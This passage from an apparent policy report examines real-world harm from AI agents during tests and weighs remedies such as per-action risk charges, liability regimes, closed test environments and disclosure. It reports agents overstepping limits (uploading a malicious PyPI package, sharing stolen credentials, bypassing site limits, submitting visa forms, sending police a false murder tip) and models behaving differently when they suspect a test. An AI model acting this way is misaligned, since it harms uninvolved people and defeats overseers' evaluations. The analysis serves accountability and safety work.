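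The main objection to rollback is moral hazard, because operators may supervise their agents less carefully if somebody else will undo the mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest funding rollback through insurance, with users paying a premium and a share of each loss. Rollback would also have done little about the credentials leaked to Mythos 5.

### Charging for each risky action

Chen would make operators pay for risk before the damage happens. The insurance charge, which depends on the safe default described earlier, is

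c(a) = ρ(L if the agent takes action a) − ρ(L if it takes the safe default)

L is the total loss by a fixed final date, and ρ is a measure of its risk. If c(a) is negative, the charge is zero.

Each agent starts with a budget. Before an action, the runtime cautiously estimates the charge. If the estimate fits within the remaining budget, the runtime deducts it and allows the action. Otherwise, it blocks the action, substitutes the safe default or asks a person. Chen proves that if all the estimates are high enough with, say, 95% probability, the true charges stay within the budget with at least that probability.

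An operator might try to avoid a large charge by splitting one action into several small ones. To prevent this, Chen bases the charge on the agent's cumulative exposure, E. If the total charge were E², for example, one action that added three units of exposure would cost 9. Three actions that added one unit each would cost 1, 3 and 5, also 9 in total. This works only within one "underwriting boundary", such as one company's actions of one type over a set period, so the contract has to stop operators from spreading actions across sessions or passing them to other agents.

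The system might have stopped the PocketOS deletion by logging it as a proposal instead of carrying it out. But if the estimator had made the same mistake as the agent about what the deletion would affect, it could have set the charge too low.

It would probably not have caught the PyPI package. The contract has to name the outside systems an agent can affect, and Anthropic and its partner believed there were none. Chen also assumes that the insurer can observe each action's exposure and attribute it before pricing the next one. That would have been very difficult in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents were sharing stolen credentials.

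Another weakness of the formula is that it doesn't reward agents for undoing lasting effects. The charge never falls below zero, so an agent that withdraws its own malicious package gets nothing back. A refund would encourage cleanup, but it might also tempt an operator to create risks in order to be refunded for removing them.

### Who should pay afterwards

On 9 October 2026, a new White House task force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm". Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the task force threatened unspecified consequences for companies that did not comply. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent prefers existing liability law to new rules, but legal experts doubt that it is strong enough. Courts also have few precedents for deciding whether the developer or the user should pay.

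Legal experts dispute whether companies should pay for all the harm their agents cause (strict liability) or only for harm caused by negligence. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo predicts that US courts will not impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove that the maker was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding a model. Another law professor, Anat Lior, replies that courts can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances, as when a self-driving car runs a red light.

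The victims would have a reasonable negligence case against Anthropic, because the company admitted that either it or its partner could have found the open connection sooner. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, all four incidents happened in tests that the same partner had built, so there might still be a dispute over how to divide the blame.

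A model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable, and they could not defend themselves by arguing that a model had acted on its own. Victims would have six years to sue after discovering an injury, so they could still sue over intrusions that come to light late. A developer that releases a model's weights would be liable for five years for foreseeable harm from anyone's use of the model, including anonymous use.

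However, the bill covers only catastrophic harm, meaning at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. None of the incidents in the previous sections comes close to these thresholds. The bill lets victims add up harm over 12 months, so a very large number of small lasting effects could in principle qualify. Companies that only deploy a model are exempt, but they could still face ordinary negligence claims.

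ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) compares liability, the "stick", with two alternatives. The "carrot" is immunity for companies that accept outside audits and disclose how they work. The "net" is a no-fault scheme that compensates victims without deciding who was to blame.

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) argue that courts are too slow and that most lawsuits end in settlements instead of expert investigations. They propose a mutual insurer owned by the leading AI companies it covers. Since one member's accident would cost all the members money, the insurer would enforce safety standards and have members review each other's incidents.

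Here is how each approach would apply to the PyPI package and the security company whose credentials it exposed:

| Approach | Who pays | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Anthropic, its testing partner or both | The company could claim its repair costs if it proved carelessness |
| Strict liability for catastrophes | The developer | No payment, because the harm was too small |
| Immunity in exchange for audits | The victim, if the immunity applies | No payment, but an audit might have found the open connection |
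| No-fault compensation | The scheme | Payment without a lawsuit, if the scheme covers small business losses |
| Mutual insurance | The member companies together | The insurer would cover what Anthropic owed, and other members would review the clean-up |

A mutual insurer could also have spread warnings by requiring members to report signs of trouble to one another. If OpenAI had reported the unauthorised internet access its staff noticed in May, Anthropic might have started searching its records nearly two months earlier. But AISI and most ordinary operators would not be members, and commercial insurers may be unwilling to cover them. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes insurers withdrawing from AI risks and proposes four policy measures to build an insurance market.

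Operators may also try to avoid paying. In an online discussion of *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, one participant objected that people would set up a limited company to run their agents. The objection was about criminal penalties, but a company with no assets could not pay compensation either. Compulsory insurance would be one answer, provided the authorities could identify uninsured operators.

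Proposals for open-source maintainers are hard to find. A maintainer's loss is usually a few hours of unpaid work, which is too little to justify a lawsuit and hard to value. A no-fault scheme with fixed payments would fit best. It could have compensated Shambaugh for the time spent replying to the attack, even though the operator never came forward by name. But it would attract false claims, since outsiders often cannot tell whether an agent or a person wrote a bad pull request.

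### Whether tests should use the live internet

AISI and Anthropic had already restricted internet access in some tests when more cases appeared. *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's tests had left 20 visa applications on a US government website. One dated from May and 19 from August, after Anthropic had stopped its cybersecurity tests because of the earlier intrusions. No official had processed any of them when Anthropic discovered them. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) describes how a Claude model also sent Philadelphia police a tip about a murder that never happened.

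Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This is justified because the people who receive a false report or run a malicious package never agreed to take part in a test. Monitoring is a weaker protection, because an agent can submit a form in a single action, before anyone can react.

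Those who favour live access worry that models behave differently when they recognise a simulation. Anthropic withheld the full results of three sets of staged scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often remarked that it was in a test, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). A company that tests only in simulations may therefore release a model with faults it has never seen, and those faults could then affect far more people.

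However, live access does not reliably solve this problem. Mythos 5 was on the real internet and still decided that it was in a simulation. A live connection does provide real websites with all their oddities, which matter for testing an agent meant to use the web.

Testers could get some of this from recorded copies of websites, or from a connection that lets agents read pages but not send anything. Such a connection would have blocked the visa applications, the police tip and the PyPI upload. But limited connections can fail too, as OpenAI's package store did. For tests that could harm strangers, the argument for a closed environment is stronger, and anyone who wants an exception should have to show what they could not learn from a copy.

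### How much to publish about what agents left

People can check their own systems for an artefact only if they know what to look for. Outsiders had to work out the name of Anthropic's package, and OpenAI has still not named the service it calls Organization 1. Hugging Face's detailed timeline is more useful to defenders.

Publication can also harm the victims. For example, releasing the configuration data that HiddenLayer recovered would help anyone who wanted to attack Hugging Face. If a report names a company whose password an agent guessed, attackers learn where to try next. Agents looking for help with a test can read the published details too.

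Waiting to disclose an incident until every victim has made repairs does not always work. Anthropic had still not reached one of the three organisations when it published its first account. Naming that organisation might have got its attention, but would also have alerted attackers to an unrepaired system.

Much of the disagreement over disclosure disappears if operators decide separately whether to publish each kind of detail. They can publish a malicious package's name, version and digital fingerprint immediately, because these help defenders and reveal little about the victims. Keys need to be revoked before publication, and stolen files should stay private. Anthropic took a middle course with the PyPI transcript, which it planned to release with light redactions.

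The hardest decision is whether to disclose the names of victims and affected services. A victim may want to stay anonymous while its customers need a warning, as they might at Organization 1. The *Infrastructure* paper points to aviation, where confidential reports let the industry learn from incidents without exposing the people who report them. Such reports would help other AI companies improve their tests, but the affected service's users would not learn from them that they should check their downloads.
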